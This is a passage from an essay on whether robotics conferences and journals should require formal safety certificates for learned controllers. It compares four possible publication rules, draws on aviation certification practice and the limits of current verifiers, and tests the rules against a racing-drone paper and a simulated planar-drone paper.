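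### Which controllers researchers verify

A certificate requirement would be much harder to meet for some controllers than for others. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2025) reports that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks whose activation functions are made of straight-line pieces, such as ReLU. The most capable robot controllers increasingly use transformers or diffusion models, the latter of which produce a motion by gradually removing noise from a random one. Researchers have only begun to verify these kinds of networks.

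The range of machines studied is also narrow. Methods that follow sets of states need an accurate model without randomness, and researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. In one example from the survey, Sun and others (2019) proved properties of a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions and senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. Their proof assumes linear equations of motion and divides the possible states into a finite number of regions. Manganaris and colleagues consider such a division unrealistic for most environments, and the number of regions can grow too quickly for a computer to handle.

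Run-time monitors, which check for errors while the robot is working, have been more successful on complex machines, including real robots with one or two arms. Their guarantees are weaker because they detect problems during operation instead of ruling them out beforehand. Manganaris and colleagues expect verification in general to give up some of its strong guarantees to cover more complex robots. For long tasks in uncertain surroundings, they consider probabilistic guarantees over short periods the most feasible option. A publication rule that accepted only complete proofs would therefore require the kind of guarantee they expect the field to relax.

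### How aviation approves learned systems

Aviation is a precedent for requiring evidence in advance, but its regulators judge a product in its intended use. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that third parties did not yet have a method for certifying machine-learning software. Established standards assume that programmers write a program's rules, whereas a network learns its rules from data.

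The review also describes an alternative from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which asks developers to show three things:

- the defined behaviour is what people actually want,
- the system behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions,
- nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect on safety.

A mathematical certificate mainly supports the second point, because the first concerns the specification itself, which a verifier takes as given. It supports the second only if the model and the disturbance bounds represent the foreseeable conditions.

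How much evidence a developer needs depends on what the system does. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* contrasts software that supports operational planning with software that could directly influence aircraft control. Developers also have to show what happens when equipment fails or sensor data deteriorate. According to the article, manufacturers will probably begin with narrow applications that engineers can verify thoroughly.

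The EU is still writing its rules for AI in aviation. EASA, its aviation safety agency, published a first proposal in November 2025, according to AVweb. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a new version of its concept paper, which extends its work to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

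In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint study on using formal methods to help assure learned components. The example was a network that estimates how long an aircraft bearing will last. Formal proofs would be only part of the evidence for approval, because regulators also examine the training data, human oversight and monitoring after the system enters service.

The reviewer of a research paper usually has no particular product to judge. The same network might later control a toy flown indoors or a drone carrying parcels over a street, and these uses need different specifications. In aviation, the intended use largely determines what a developer has to prove, but in a paper the authors choose what to prove.

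### Who has argued for what

The best-known call for robots to be certified is a letter in *Nature*, *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation*. In it, Robu, Flynn and Lane (2018) suggested that robots working in hazardous places, such as offshore wind farms and nuclear reactors, should have to certify their own safe operation. A robot would collect data during its task and check them against its mission plan, with little help from human operators. This is run-time monitoring and does not involve a proof made in advance. The letter proposes nothing about publication.

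Strawn and Sokol's (2023) discussion of regulation in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* is about deployment. They want regulators to use tools such as probabilistic safety filters when assessing robots that move among pedestrians. They discuss several forms of regulation, including licensing before use and "sandboxing", which permits supervised use of a technology that might otherwise be banned. They also describe the US Department of Defense's position that accepting only near-perfect results would hurt innovation, and that operators need accurate predictions of performance.

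A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, comes closer to a rule about research claims. Its author is developing a device that sits between a controller and its motors and enforces limits on quantities such as speed and force. The author thinks anyone who claims that such a device works should support the claim with tests, and release the configuration, software version and results in a form that others can rerun. The author is unsure whether this part of a robot matters as much as perception or planning, and worries that unnecessary stops could tempt people to bypass the device.

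None of these proposals would require a certificate for publication. Where the debate below attributes evidence or an argument to a named source, that source has published it. The remaining arguments follow from the technical results, and no work discussed here advocates them.

### Four possible rules

A conference or journal that wanted to require something could choose from at least four rules.

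| Rule | Papers affected | What authors must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Universal certificate | all papers with results about a learned controller | a certificate for the closed loop |
| Certified claims | papers that claim a learned controller is safe | a certificate whose specification matches the claim |
| Standard statement | all papers with results about a learned controller | the model, the sets of starting states and disturbances, the specification, the verifier and the untested assumptions, with "none" as a permitted answer |
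| Open proof files | papers that report a certificate | everything another person needs to rerun the proof |

A universal rule needs a minimum standard for the property proved and the starting set. Otherwise, a proof that the cart stays at x = 0 if it starts there would satisfy the rule. Conferences would have to set such a standard for every kind of machine, from robot hands to aircraft.

A rule about safety claims must define what counts as a claim. "The drone hit nothing in 60 flights" reports what happened, while "the drone avoids obstacles" also covers flights that nobody has made. Only the second should need a certificate, and a statistical certificate would be enough for a statistical claim.

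The standard statement could be short. For the cart with an uncertain coefficient, it might look like this:

- Model: next state = ax + u, with a between 0.9 and 1.5
- Starting states: |x| ≤ 1
- Disturbances: a may change at every step; no others
- Specification: the distance from the mark shrinks by at least a fifth at every step
- Verifier: none; proof by hand
- Untested assumptions: the range of a, exact measurements, a motor that delivers the full command

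HSCC's artifact instructions are a good starting point for open proof files. Authors submit their complete code, a list of its software dependencies, and step-by-step instructions that link each result in the paper to the script that reproduces it. For a certificate, they would add the trained network, the plant's equations, the exact specification and the verifier's version and settings.

A computer proof is often easier to repeat than a robot experiment. The *Call for Artifacts* from sysartifacts, which serves computer-systems research, accepts proofs that a computer can check but not physical objects such as computer hardware. It also excludes pen-and-paper proofs, because evaluators often lack the time and expertise to review them. The ARCH-COMP competition for closed-loop verifiers already reruns proofs routinely. Participants submit their tools with everything needed to run them, and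 an automated system runs them all on the same hardware (*ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, 2026).

### Arguments for requiring certificates

A certificate turns a vague claim into one that others can check. "Safe" could mean many things, whereas "|x| ≤ 1 at every later step" is either true or false for a given model. Reviewers could compare the specification with the paper's wording and object if the paper claims more than the specification states.

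A certificate does not stop authors from overstating it. Curcio and colleagues claimed more for their walking figure than their certificate supports, and Pan and colleagues claimed more for their drone than their measurements show. Both groups would have passed a check that only looked for a certificate. Readers can notice the discrepancy because the papers state what the guarantee covers and report the measurements. This is evidence for the standard statement and, if reviewers compare the wording with the proof, for certified claims, but it gives little support to a universal rule.

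Supporters could also point out that other people reuse published controllers. Most of the publicly available controllers that Curcio and colleagues tested failed on safety, and a researcher who builds on one of them may inherit the fault without knowing it. But the tests found these failures in simulation, without formal proof, so a much less demanding requirement would have exposed them.

A certificate may not apply to a new user's machine, as opponents can point out, but if the proof files are open, the user can change the plant's equations and run the verifier again. The old certificate may also save work, since finding a suitable Lyapunov function is often harder than checking one. Requiring researchers to release existing proofs would therefore help people who reuse controllers, even if researchers could still publish controllers without proofs.

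Another argument for requiring a certificate is that researchers would find unsafe methods before others adopt them. Researchers would also have a reason to consider verification during training, when changes are easiest. At ARCH-COMP, for instance, training for robustness made a controller much faster to verify.

Yet verifiers have improved without any such rule, as the faster proofs about the ACAS Xu networks show. Supporters can reply that this progress came mainly from people who already work on verification, and that a requirement would bring in those who train the most capable robots. They may be right, but a requirement would bring in those researchers only if they could meet it, and otherwise they would publish elsewhere.

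### Arguments against requiring them

The most serious objection to a universal rule is that it would favour small systems and easy properties. A researcher working on a pendulum could comply in an afternoon, while one working on a humanoid that follows spoken instructions might never be able to. Authors could also shrink the starting set or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds.

The two-stage review planned by RSS could help with the second problem. Reviewers could agree on the specification and the starting set at the first stage, before the authors know whether the proof will succeed. The authors would then have to report the result for that specification, even if it was negative. This would not help with controllers that are too complex for any verifier.

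For those controllers, supporters of a requirement could accept a certificate for a safety filter. But the proof for a filter does not depend on the network, so it gives no information about the network, which is usually the subject of the paper. Two papers about very different networks could include the same filter and proof. The rule might encourage good engineering in the laboratory, but it wouldn't help reviewers judge the research.

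A universal rule could also delay findings about failures. Taken literally, it would have kept Bak and Tran from publishing the collisions they found in the ACAS Xu prototype, because no one can certify that an unsafe controller is safe. Supporters could easily fix this by accepting a counterexample in place of a certificate, but sometimes the verifier finds neither, as in the spacecraft-docking task at ARCH-COMP. A failure on real hardware may not meet the revised rule either if the model does not reproduce it.

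Such failures, like the crashes in Cao and colleagues' experiments, can be informative. NeurIPS has a separate category for papers whose main contribution is to explain a negative result, although it sets a high bar for them. A rule that made such papers harder to publish would hide some of the best evidence about when certificates fail.

Certificates can create false confidence too. Verifiers have returned false proofs because of programming errors, and a correct proof about the wrong model guarantees little about the machine. A required certificate might also go unread, because reviewers at CoRL do not have to read appendices and those at RSS 2026 could ignore supplements. Readers might then wrongly assume that someone had checked the proof.

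Supporters can reply that readers also misjudge ordinary tests, and that the remedy is to list the assumptions and let others rerun the proof. Rerunning it with the same faulty verifier would repeat the error, but open proof files also let outsiders check the proof with a second verifier and look for mistakes in the model and the specification. This reply answers the objection for the standard statement and open proof files. It defends the other two rules less well, because they would probably lead more people to treat a certificate as a seal of approval. The evidence so far does not show how strongly readers would react.

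Publishing a controller is different from deploying it. A paper can report a flight in an empty hall, where a crash would damage only the drone. If an experiment does endanger people, it does so before the paper is submitted, so a publication rule comes too late to protect them. Whoever later deploys the controller on a street knows the machine, the surroundings and the people nearby, and can choose a specification that fits.

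Researchers often release the trained network with the paper, and anyone can install it the same day. This is a reason to set conditions on releasing a network or using it near people, but not on publishing findings. The NeurIPS ethics code makes a similar distinction. It asks authors to add safeguards when they release models with a high risk of misuse, but does not prevent them from describing the research.

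### Two drones as test cases

The four rules give very different results for two papers about learned drone controllers. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues presented Swift, a quadrotor that races using its own camera and motion sensors. They trained its controller in simulation and used data from real flights to correct the simulator. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and some of its defeats involved collisions. The paper claims that Swift is fast but does not claim that it is safe.

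The other is Shi and colleagues' simulated planar drone, in the version whose controller receives the full state. Its certificate proves that the drone converges to its target from every state in a certified region.

| Rule | Racing drone | Planar drone |
|---|---|---|
| Universal certificate | cannot be published | can be published |
| Certified claims | can be published, since it makes no safety claim | can be published, since the proof matches the claim of stability |
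| Standard statement | can be published, with "none" for specification and verifier | can be published, with a complete entry |
| Open proof files | does not apply | authors release the network, equations, Lyapunov function and settings |

Swift's control network has two hidden layers of 128 neurons, fewer than the 300 neurons in each ACAS Xu network, so its size is not the obstacle to certification. A certificate for the whole race would need a model of what the camera sees, a bound on the errors of the corrected simulator, and a bound on what the human opponent might do. The opponent's actions can hardly be bounded, because the opponent can fly straight into Swift. Any proof that Swift never collides would have to exclude some situations that occurred in the actual races.

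Swift's designers could still comply with a carelessly written universal rule. They might prove that the network never commands more thrust than the motors can deliver, which is easy if the software caps commands at that limit. The paper would have a valid certificate that doesn't cover gates, opponents or crashes.

Under a stricter standard, the universal rule would exclude a controller that had raced against champions and admit one tested only in simulation. The racing paper shows what a learned controller can do on a real machine, while the simulation paper shows what researchers can prove about a simple model. Neither result can replace the other, so a rule that accepts only proofs would lose important evidence.

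The rule about safety claims gives sensible results for both papers, but it depends on how authors phrase their findings. If Kaufmann and colleagues had written that Swift "safely" passes through gates, the rule would have required a certificate or a statistical guarantee. They could instead have complied by deleting the word, which would have made the paper more accurate, but readers would have learned nothing new about the risk of a crash.

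The standard statement is useful for both papers. For Swift, it would show that nobody has proved a safety property and that the vision system relies on surroundings similar to those in training. The planar drone paper contains a proof, but its statement would list more untested assumptions, including those about wind, sideways motion, sensor errors, motor delays and rounding in the computer. Someone choosing a controller for a real drone would need this information at least as much as the certificate.

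Conferences could introduce the statement with little extra work. CoRL reviewers already check the limitations section for honesty about assumptions and failure modes, and the statement would add about six lines there. Verification conferences could check open proof files in the artifact evaluations they already run. Robotics conferences would need volunteers who can operate a verifier, but only for papers that report a certificate. Conferences could reasonably go further and require the certificate itself for claims of guaranteed safety, since such claims are unsupported without one.
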